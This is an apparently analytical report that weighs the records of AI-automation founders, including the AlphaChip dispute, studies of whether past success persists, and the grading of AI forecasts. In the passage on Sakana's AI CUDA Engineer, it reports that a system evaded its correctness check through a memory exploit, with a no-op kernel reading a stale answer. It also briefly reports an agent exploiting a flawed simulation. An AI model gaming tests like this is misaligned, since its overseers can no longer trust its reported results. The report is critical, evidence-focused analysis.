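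Jeff Clune's work is much closer to Recursive's plan. In 2019 he proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn a network's design, its learning method and its training problems instead of having people design them. POET, which he developed at Uber with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, tested the idea of generating the training problems automatically. It paired simulated walkers with obstacle courses, made random changes to the courses, and kept the ones that were neither too easy nor too hard. It also moved walkers between courses, and some used skills they had learned elsewhere to cross courses that a walker could not master by training on them directly.

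Clune's best-known result is Go-Explore, which he developed with Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga, Lehman and Stanley. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things right before scoring, and most learning programs made little progress. Go-Explore kept an archive of places it had reached, returned to a promising one and explored from there. It averaged more than 43,000 points without any hints about the game, almost four times the previous best. Critics objected that it returned to old places by restoring a saved game, which is impossible in most real situations. The 2021 *Nature* paper included a version that had learned to get back without restoring a saved game.

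The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune also worked on, applies much the same idea to coding agents. He also co-authored the AI Scientist, so he has the most direct experience of automating AI research of any of the founders. However, he did nearly all of this work with others, and his walkers and game-playing programs needed few resources to test.

Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London, led research on open-ended learning at Google DeepMind. He was the senior author of the first Genie paper (2024), which described a model that turns a single picture into a simple, playable world. The model learned from internet videos of games, without labels showing which buttons the players pressed. The paper won an award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and Google DeepMind has since built two more capable versions. Genie could supply the endless new environments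 that Clune's plan requires, but building it took a large team and Google's compute. Rocktäschel also worked on Promptbreeder, a small early system related to the hyperagents. It evolved instructions for a language model along with the instructions for changing them.

Yuandong Tian led work on reinforcement learning, reasoning and AI-guided optimisation at Meta, according to The Next Web (2026). His team's ELF OpenGo reproduced DeepMind's AlphaZero for the game of Go and beat top professionals in all 20 games. The reproduction used about 2,000 graphics processors, and the team released the code. Tian later worked on GaLore, which reduces the memory needed to train a language model. People devised GaLore, but it is the kind of ordinary AI R&D that an automated system would have to produce.

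Josh Tobin was one of the first 25 people at OpenAI, according to Amplify Partners' *announcing our investment in recursive super intelligence*. His main early result was domain randomisation, which trains a robot's vision in a simulation with constantly changing colours, textures and lighting, so that the real world looks like another variation. OpenAI used a more automated version of this method to train a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. Tobin then founded Gantry, which helped companies monitor and improve their models, and returned to OpenAI to lead Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Amplify Partners invested in both Gantry and Recursive, so it is not a neutral source on him, but Deep Research is widely used. It automates reading but does not run experiments.

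Tim Shi, another early member of OpenAI, was the first author of *World of Bits* (2017), written with Andrej Karpathy and others. *World of Bits* gave agents web pages to operate with a mouse and keyboard, years before language models made such agents useful, and researchers continued to use its tasks as a benchmark. Shi then co-founded Cresta and, according to the investor South Park Commons, launched a product based on GPT there in 2019. The remaining co-founder, Alexey Dosovitskiy, was the first author of the 2020 paper on the Vision Transformer, a model that applied the transformer to images and that other researchers have adopted very widely.

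Few start-ups have this many founders whose work others went on to use. But most of that work was ordinary research done by people, and the part that resembles Recursive's plan was mostly done in games and simulations. The company's own 2026 results are better evidence of whether the approach works on language models.

### AlphaChip

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, the founders of Ricursive, have the record that best matches their company's plan, but it is also the most disputed. Mirhoseini was a lead author on a 2017 Google paper that made mixture-of-experts layers work in very large language networks. Many leading models now use them. But she and Goldie are best known for their later work on AlphaChip.

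AlphaChip works on one step of chip design, arranging the components in a section of the chip called a block. A block may contain a few hundred large components called macros, mostly memory, and up to millions of tiny ones. Engineers usually place the macros first, and a bad arrangement leads to long wires, which slow the chip and increase its power use.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained an agent to put the macros on a grid one at a time. Older software then adds the small components, and the agent gets a reward for the finished layout. The agent tries to make this cost as low as possible:

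wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The weights are from the version that outsiders later tested. Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. The wire length is an estimate, because working out the real routes would take too long. For each connection, the software draws the smallest rectangle that contains the connected components, then adds the rectangle's width to its height. For example, components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) need a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

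AlphaChip first trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's TPUs. The paper, in *Nature*, reported that AlphaChip could then produce a layout in under six hours that was as good as or better than a human expert's on all key measures. The paper also compared AlphaChip with people and with RePlAce, an academic program, on five blocks. In all five, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout than in the other two, but AlphaChip's wires were longer than RePlAce's in three.

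### The critics' case

The first challenge came from inside Google, where Satrajit Chatterjee and colleagues wrote *Stronger Baselines*, a paper in which AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but early on it also accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck. Google declined to publish the paper in 2022 and dismissed Chatterjee. He sued, alleging that Google fired him for objecting to fraud, and they settled in 2024. Goldie and Mirhoseini have always denied misconduct.

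Outsiders could not simply rerun the experiments, because Google kept four of the five test blocks and all the practice blocks private. It released code in January 2022 but left out some important parts. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts at the University of California, San Diego, and tested the method on public chip designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence generally did better.

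Andrew Kahng initially supported the paper. He explains in *For the Record* that he reviewed it for *Nature* and then wrote the accompanying commentary. In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that it was investigating the paper's performance claims. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported that the journal retracted Kahng's commentary the next day because he had changed his assessment. He had a stake in the matter, since his group had also developed RePlAce.

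The harshest critic was Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, who argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that errors had substantially undermined the integrity of the *Nature* paper. He published a longer version in 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Some of his objections can be checked without new experiments. For instance, the *Nature* paper did not say how skilled its human experts were or how long they had worked, and it claimed improvements in timing although the agent's cost function does not measure timing. But Markov had co-written *Stronger Baselines*, one of the two studies he relied on, and did not disclose this in the article. The publisher, ACM, has since attached an expression of concern while it investigates the article's content and disclosures.

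### Google's reply and a second test

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego group had not tested their method properly. They said the group had skipped the practice stage, which they compared to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, without first letting it see a game of Go. They also said the group had collected experience with 26 parallel programs instead of 512, stopped training too early, and used designs for older manufacturing processes.

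They also described a 2020 test at Google in which engineers judged layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing where they came from. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. They said the tools' licences did not allow them to publish the full comparison.

*Nature* finished its investigation in 2024. It let the paper stand and published an addendum, in which the authors gave more details and named the method AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues quote the journal as finding "little that actually needs correcting". Google also released an AlphaChip model pre-trained on its TPU blocks. But it did not provide results on public benchmarks when Communications of the ACM asked for them for the article *Updates Spark Uproar*.

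The San Diego group then repeated its tests to address most of Google's objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which passed peer review in 2025, used Google's pre-trained model, 256 programs to collect experience, twice the recommended amount of training, and designs based on a modern 7-nanometre process. On the one chip design Google had made public, the group's AlphaChip run reached a cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google had reported. This makes it hard to attribute the group's other results to running AlphaChip badly.

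The lengths below are in metres of finished wiring on three of the group's 7-nanometre designs, and shorter is better.

| Design | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Commercial tool | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane (133 macros) | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot (220 macros) | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool Group (324 macros) | 27.2 | 26.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

AlphaChip used much more computing, needing the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours for one version of BlackParrot, compared with about 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than three for the commercial tool. Cheng and colleagues also made 30 good layouts and checked whether a lower cost, the number the agent was learning to reduce, meant a better chip. On a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, the cost scored 0.40 for finished wire length but only 0.05 and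 0.09 for two measures of timing, so it had little to do with how fast the chip would run.

Some of the new results favoured Google. Practice did help AlphaChip, which failed to learn anything useful without it on the largest 7-nanometre design. AlphaChip also beat simulated annealing on a measure of timing more often than not. The group had earlier criticised AlphaChip for gaining from seeing an initial layout made by other software, but it no longer found such a gain.

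### Where the AlphaChip dispute stands

Google has kept using AlphaChip. According to Goldie and colleagues, it laid out 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, as well as seven in a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips. The growing number of blocks suggests that Google's chip engineers found the layouts good enough to use, since a company is unlikely to risk a product worth billions of dollars to defend an old paper.

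But this does not prove that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. It may do well on new TPU blocks because it was trained on earlier ones, and still do badly on unfamiliar designs. That would explain why Google's blind test and the San Diego results differ, but outsiders cannot check this without Google's private blocks. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the *Nature* claims. In 2026 Thomas Andersen of Synopsys, which sells competing tools, said that attempts to use reinforcement learning in the core of chip design software had not really worked out.

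The public evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in *Nature*. AlphaChip is useful at Google, but on public designs it is usually worse than a good commercial tool. For Ricursive, the most relevant part of the record may be that its founders persuaded cautious engineers to put an AI's work into real chips, which Goldie and colleagues say took a long time. They had help, as the *Nature* paper had 18 other authors and Google DeepMind singles out five colleagues for continuing the work of getting the method into production.

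AlphaChip also automated only one of the many steps a new chip takes. The company's recent work is broader. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model that the company trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, as a general-purpose variant of the model behind its chip design platform. The new model scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests agents that work from a command line. A model almost eight times its size scored slightly lower, at 80.1. So Ricursive can train a good coding model, but the benchmark does not test chip design.

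### Sakana AI's founders

Llion Jones, who founded Sakana with David Ha and Ren Ito in 2023, helped invent the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) lists its eight authors as equal contributors and credits Jones with experimenting with variants of the model and writing the first version of the code. The design's use in almost every language model since then confirms that it works. The transformer was designed without automated search, so it is evidence of Jones's ability as a researcher and engineer, but not of the merits of Sakana's approach.

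Ha's earlier research is closer to what Sakana does. In *World Models* (2018), he and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed the Gödel machine, trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a video game. The agent found that it could stop the monsters from shooting by moving in a certain way, but this relied on a flaw in the imitation and failed in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reported the flaw and made the imitation harder to exploit by adding randomness.

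At Sakana, Ha and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to combine existing models into new ones, and open-source developers soon offered similar tools. In an outside test of Sakana's first AI Scientist, Joeran Beel and colleagues (2025) found that coding errors ruined five of its 12 experiments and that the system presented well-known ideas as new.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana's most serious public mistake came in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system that rewrote parts of machine learning programs as faster GPU kernels. It used language models to propose kernels and evolution to improve them. Sakana said the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks.

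People who tried the kernels soon found problems. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a copy of a news report, says that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in the code.

Sakana confirmed that its system had found a way around the test. In a statement preserved in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company said that a "memory exploit" had let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers, and that the system could find other loopholes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a typical trick of this kind. The test first runs the correct program, which leaves its answer in the computer's memory. It then runs a new kernel that does nothing and therefore finishes extremely fast. If the kernel's output goes to the same place in memory, the test finds the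 old answer there and accepts it.

By coincidence, Mirhoseini's laboratory at Stanford built KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used. A rough calculation would have shown that some speed-ups were implausibly large. Suppose a kernel adds two one-gigabyte lists of numbers and stores the one-gigabyte result. A chip that can move 3,000 gigabytes a second needs at least one millisecond to move those three gigabytes. If PyTorch takes 1.2 milliseconds, no correct kernel can be more than 1.2 times as fast. Larger gains are possible when a kernel combines several steps and so moves less data, but a hundredfold gain over well-optimised code is suspect.

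Sakana apologised within days, tightened the test and said it would revise the paper and its results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 401* that the system had "essentially marked its own homework". He still expected AI-written kernels to be used in practice, and AlphaEvolve's faster routine for training Gemini appeared three months later. In September 2025 Lange and colleagues published a stricter set of tests designed to catch this kind of cheating.

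The episode counts against Sakana, despite its quick correction, because Ha had seen an agent exploit a flawed simulation in 2018 and the company still published without ruling out something similar. The mistake was easy to catch, since anyone with a suitable graphics processor could run the kernels. Outsiders would have much more trouble checking a claim about a private training run.

### The leading labs

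The people in charge of automation at the leading labs have stronger records in building large models, though their own contributions are harder to separate from those of their teams. Jakub Pachocki, who became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024, began as a champion competitive programmer and worked on fast graph algorithms. He helped lead OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in 2019, and the GPT-4 credits list him as the overall lead for pre-training. Both systems worked, but each took a large team and an enormous amount of compute, and people directed the research.

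Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a theoretical physicist before he turned to AI. In 2020 he, Sam McCandlish and others at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as the model grows. If there is enough data and compute, then

loss ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

where *N* is the number of parameters. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so the loss falls by about 5%. Other laboratories confirmed the general pattern, and it became one of the main reasons for building larger models.

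But the practical advice in Kaplan's paper turned out to be wrong. It implied that a lab with ten times as much compute should make its model more than five times as large and use less than twice as much data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should each grow by about 3.2 times. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on far more text than usual, and it beat a model four times its size that had used the same compute. Kaplan's result is still highly relevant to automated research, because labs need patterns like the one he found to predict whether an idea that works on a small model will help a large one.

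Before working on AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind, Matej Balog and Alexander Novikov worked there on AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication in 2022, two mathematicians in Austria improved on one of its methods. Of the people discussed here, Balog and Novikov have perhaps the clearest record of building search systems whose discoveries hold up, although they have had Google's compute and have mostly worked on problems with exact answers.

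The table sorts the main results by how well they have held up.

| Status | Result | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The transformer | Jones and seven others | Nearly all language models use it |
| Confirmed | GloVe word vectors | Socher, Pennington and Manning | Wide use by other researchers for several years |
| Confirmed | Go-Explore's method of returning to old places | Clune and colleagues | A later version worked without restoring saved games |
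| Confirmed | Loss falls predictably as models grow | Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues | Other laboratories found the same general pattern |
| Confirmed | AlphaTensor's multiplication methods | Balog, Novikov and colleagues | Anyone can check the algebra |
| Confirmed | Google uses AlphaChip layouts in its chips | Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues | Several generations of TPU; critics question only what this proves |
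| Disputed | AlphaChip is better than human experts and existing tools | Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues | Google's private tests support it, and most tests on public designs do not |
| Disputed | The AI Scientist can do sound research by itself | Ha, Clune and colleagues | One workshop paper passed review, but outside testers found serious errors |
| Withdrawn | Kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch | Lange, Ha and colleagues | Sakana admitted that some kernels had avoided the correctness check |
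| Withdrawn | *Nature*'s favourable commentary on AlphaChip | Kahng | He changed his assessment after publication |
| Replaced | Spend most extra compute on larger models | Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues | DeepMind's Chinchilla did better with more data |

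## How well does a person's past success predict the next one?

Researchers have measured how well one success predicts the next in large samples of scientists, programmers and company founders. These samples don't focus on people who start AI research companies, so the findings are only a rough guide to how much weight such a founder's record deserves.

### Luck and a stable personal factor

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, followed 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he did late in his career, after Yale had made him retire. The papers after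 a physicist's most-cited one were, on average, no better cited than the papers before it.

Physicists still differed from one another in how well their papers usually did. Sinatra and colleagues describe this with the formula

*c* = *Q* × *p*

Here *c* is the number of citations, *p* is the project's potential, which is a matter of luck, and *Q* is a factor specific to the scientist. If a project has a *p* of 10, a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 gets 12 citations from it and one with a *Q* of 5 gets 50. *Q* hardly changes over a career. For 95% of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, the difference in *Q* between the first and second halves of their careers was no larger than chance could explain.

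But luck (*p*) varies much more than *Q* does. The variance of ln *p* is 0.93, while that of ln *Q* is 0.21. A project one standard deviation luckier than average therefore gets about 2.6 times the usual citations, while a scientist one standard deviation better than average gets about 1.6 times.

This makes a single hit weak evidence about its author, for the same reason that the best of many training runs is weak evidence about a code change. Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's curse applies here too. If someone has written *n* papers, the share of their lead over the average scientist that is likely to last is

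0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/*n*)

Suppose that a scientist's papers so far have typically received ten times the usual number of citations.

| Papers so far | Share of the lead likely to last | Expected citations of the next paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.5 times the usual number |
| 5 | 53% | 3.4 times |
| 20 | 82% | 6.6 times |

The calculation treats each paper as a separate draw and ignores co-authors, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Recent Irish data fit that pattern. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (Sajindra and Ó Colgáin, 2026) found that researchers with more than one highly cited paper in a year tended to keep producing them, although its data cover only four years.

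Software is closer to AI R&D than physics is. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) studied about 14,000 programmers and measured each project by how many other software packages came to depend on it. The timing of a programmer's biggest hit was again close to random. A stable personal factor explained about a fifth of the tendency for success to persist, and the rest looked like momentum that fades. This estimate is uncertain, because other reasonable ways of handling the data put the personal factor's share at a third or even all of the tendency. The study also compared 421 people before and after the arrival of ChatGPT and found no detectable change in the role of the personal factor, but a sample that small could have missed a moderate change.

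### Hot streaks

*Q* is not perfectly constant. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that 90% of 20,040 scientists had at least one period when their work was clearly better than usual. Most of these scientists had only one such streak, typically lasting about 3.7 years. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as chance would predict. This is compatible with the physics result because a streak can begin at any point in a career, so the timing of each hit still seems random.

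The age of a success therefore matters. A famous paper from ten years ago probably belongs to a streak that has ended, while one from last year may be followed by more good work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a streak is still going, because scientists don't publish more during one.

The timing of a researcher's best work is not always random. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* reports that professors typically published their most-cited article before they got tenure, even after the researchers allowed for age. The underlying study, *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), found the usual random pattern in its comparison groups, including scientists outside universities. This suggests that incentives can affect when people do their best work. Leaving a laboratory to run a company also changes a researcher's incentives a great deal.

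### How much belongs to the institution?

Some of a scientist's apparent ability may come from their institution. Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, studied nearly 40,000 life scientists who changed institutions. If institutions explained all of the variation in output, a scientist who moved to one with 20% higher average output would become 20% more productive. Chandra and Xu estimate that institutions explain 50 to 60% of the variation, and that the presence of star researchers explains about two-thirds of that share. Scientists also seem to lose the advantage when they leave.

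Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, found nearly the opposite when they compared the output of 11,535 American professors who moved with each one's trend before the move. Publications stayed within about 5% of that trend, even for professors who went to more prestigious universities. Citations showed no lasting improvement either.

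The two studies measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chandra and Xu count papers in 15 life science journals and compare institutions by output per scientist. Yan and Ni cover all fields and rank universities by prestige, but moving to a more prestigious university does not necessarily make a person more productive. An earlier version of Chandra and Xu's paper, *Where Discovery Happens* (2025), also cites an estimate that the university's share is only one-fifth in research that patents build on. So the institution's share could be anywhere from very little to more than half.

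The larger figure would make what founders did at Google or OpenAI a poor guide to how their start-up will do. Hiring several strong researchers together, as Recursive did, might recreate some of the benefit of star colleagues, but it would not replace Google's compute. Life scientists and most professors never had to give up that kind of resource when they moved.

### Founders who try again

The best-known study of repeat founders is by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*. It covers 8,753 founders of companies with venture capital, and counts a company as a success if it went public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. After adjusting for things such as industry and year, the researchers estimated these chances of success:

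| Founder's record | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Succeeded last time | 30.3% |
| Failed last time | 21.8% |
| First company | 20.9% |

*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner, 2010), an earlier summary by one of the researchers, gave 20% and 18% for the last two groups. In both sets of figures, past success helps, but about 70% of previously successful founders did not succeed again.

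Founders' success persisted partly because those who had picked a good industry and year to start a company were more likely to do so again. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders with good timing also tended to outperform their competitors the next time, and Gompers and colleagues think this was partly because a good reputation attracts engineers, suppliers and customers.

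Failure was much less informative than success. Zunino et al. explain that success requires both skill and luck, so a founder who lacks either will fail. Suppose that half of all founders are skilled, that a skilled founder succeeds one time in five, and that an unskilled founder never does. One success then proves that a founder is skilled, but one failure lowers the chance of it only from 50% to 44%.

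Later studies have mixed results. *Serial Entrepreneurship* (Lafontaine and Shaw, 2016) found that Texas shop owners with earlier business experience kept their next shop open longer. *When Starting Companies, Experience Matters* (Walsh, 2019) describes research in which repeat founders' companies had higher sales and productivity. But *Success is good but failure is not so bad either* (Nahata, 2019) found that investors gave previously successful founders higher valuations even though repeat founders' start-ups performed worse. The business magazine *Entrepreneur* lists British and Norwegian studies that found no difference between new and repeat founders. *What Matters Most?* (2025) combined 13 studies that used AI to predict which start-ups would succeed, and founders' characteristics were not among the four most useful kinds of information. Keeping a shop open is also very different from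 going public, and neither is much like automating research.

### Why records look better than they should

People who fail early tend to disappear from the data. Sinatra and colleagues' main sample leaves out physicists who quit within 20 years. Gompers and colleagues could follow up only founders who raised venture capital again, and 708 of their 8,753 did. Of those 708, 37% had succeeded with their first company, compared with 25% of all founders, so they were already an unusual group before their second attempt. This selection may also explain why founders who had failed did slightly better than beginners, since investors had presumably turned down the least promising ones.

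Fame also brings resources. According to PitchBook figures in EU-Startups' *Serial founders are in demand* (2023), repeat founders raise about 2.5 times as much as new ones in the earliest funding rounds. Investors do not fund founders purely on merit. In *Financing The Next VC-Backed Startup*, Hebert, Tookes and Yimfor (2024) compared men and women who had co-founded the same company. After a success, the women who raised money again got 25% less than the men, although their next companies were no less likely to end in a sale or a public listing. The comparison of how those next companies ended covers only 588 founders.

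To predict which company will do well, we don't need to know whether skill or money causes the next success. Recursive's $650 million improves its chances however it raised the money. But money raised on a reputation is weak evidence that the founders are right about the technology, because funding more experiments can't make a wrong method work.

Credit for a discovery can also be a misleading guide to a person's future success. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that several people often make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. AI has similar pairs, such as word2vec and GloVe. The first people to make a discovery may well be very able, but others in the field would often have made it soon anyway.

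### Using a record with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a founder's record with the base rate, which is how often similar teams succeed. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds with the record = base-rate odds × *P*(record | success) / *P*(record | failure)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common such a record is among teams that eventually succeed than among teams that fail.

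As an illustration, imagine 1,000 teams with a base rate of 5%, so 50 succeed and 950 fail. Suppose that 60% of the successful teams had an impressive record at the start, and so did 20% of the others. The record is then three times as likely for a success as for a failure. It belongs to 30 teams that succeed and 190 that fail, so the chance of success for a team with this record is

30 / (30 + 190) ≈ 14%

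The team's record almost triples its chance of success, but the team will probably still fail. People often misjudge this because they notice that most successful teams had strong founders but forget how many unsuccessful teams did too.

An odds ratio of three is high for a purely commercial record. In Gompers and colleagues' data, a previously successful founder's odds of success were about 1.6 times those of a first-time founder, or about 2.1 times when the researchers compared whole companies. The table shows both 1.6 and 3.

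| Base rate | Chance if the ratio is 1.6 | Chance if the ratio is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 14% |
| 20% | 29% | 43% |
| 50% | 62% | 75% |

A forecast of someone's next success depends more on the base rate than on their record, and the base rate depends on what counts as success. A quarter of the companies in the venture capital sample went public, but Lenat's programs and the Singularity Institute's plans never led to sustained self-improvement. A company could also sell useful coding models for years without automating AI research, so a forecaster has to decide which outcome to predict.

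A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent achievements, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would multiply the odds by nine and raise a 5% chance to 32%. If two founders are both famous for the same paper, it counts only once, and the chance rises only to 14%. The same problem arises if the base rate comes from start-ups that raised hundreds of millions of dollars, because their investors already took the founders' records into account.

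### Will this team succeed, or will anyone?

A founder's track record is mainly evidence about how the founder's own team will do. It is much less useful for forecasting AI progress, which depends on whether anyone in the field succeeds.

Suppose that 20 teams each have an independent 5% chance of automating AI research by some date. The chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

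If one team has the impressive record from the example, its chance of success rises from 5% to 14%, but the chance that anyone succeeds rises only from 64% to 67%.

Real teams are not independent, since they use similar methods and face the same obstacles. Suppose there is a 10% chance that current methods are good enough, in which case each team has an even chance of succeeding. Otherwise, every team fails. Each team's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that anyone succeeds is only about 10%. Replacing one team's founders with the best researchers in the world would barely change that figure, because at least one of the other 19 teams would almost certainly succeed if the methods were good enough.

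Track records can still provide some evidence about the whole field. Gompers and colleagues found that some founders are good at choosing when to enter an industry, so if several such founders start companies now, that is weak evidence that the time is right. But they measured success by public listings, and a good time to sell shares is not always a good time to solve a technical problem. A result that other people can reproduce is better evidence, because it shows that a method works and lets every other team use it.

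## How accurate have forecasts by builders and observers been?

A dated forecast is a more direct guide to someone's judgement about AI than their career is, because anyone can check it once the date has passed. But some of the best-known forecasts are hard to check because their wording doesn't make clear what would count as success.

### OpenAI's research intern

In a late October 2025 post, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces the post, which did not define either system.

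On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks with a person in charge, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

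The definition is also fairly easy to meet. It sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help, and it leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. An agent that finished one in ten three-day tasks would arguably qualify.

Some outside evidence does support OpenAI's verdict. In November METR put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, more than three eight-hour working days. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the figure in early September would have been about 17 hours, or two working days. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined, as OpenAI's definition requires. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

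The forecast probably came true by the published definition. Its success is weaker evidence of foresight, because a company can put staff and compute into reaching its own target and then decide what counts as reaching it.

The March 2028 goal is still open, and the same problem could arise again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI describes it as one that "can work under human supervision". These descriptions are compatible, but they leave much open to interpretation. For a fair test, OpenAI would need to specify the tasks, the success rate and the permitted amount of human help well before the deadline.

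### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He did not make clear whose code he meant or whether he was counting lines.

jessicata, who reviews AI predictions every year on LessWrong, judged this "false in the relevant sense" as of September 2025. One commenter replied that lines of code are a natural way to measure an amount of code, but still thought Amodei was probably wrong. Another linked to an evaluation that found the forecast false even at Anthropic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts it as a miss.

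Judging by Anthropic's later figures, Amodei's forecast seems to have been wrong mostly about timing. By May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. Amodei was too early by at least eight months about his own company, and probably by much more about everyone else. But anyone who dismissed the forecast as hype would have badly underestimated how much code Claude would soon write.

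Anthropic has also said it expects "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, tried to define it precisely enough to check, and concluded that it was unlikely to come true. The deadline has not quite passed, but the forecast looks too early because, in its ratings for August 2026, Anthropic found AI fully autonomous in none of the AI R&D work it measured.

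### AI 2027

The most closely watched outside forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain fully automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence, all during 2027.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had already moved to 2028. For example, if someone gives a 10% chance to 2026, 25% to 2027, 18% to 2028 and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028 because the total doesn't pass 50% until then.

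In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, a change that took 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality.

Individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Coding time horizons grew at 104% of the predicted pace on one version of the forecast and 66% on another. The versions differ because the originally published graph contained an error.

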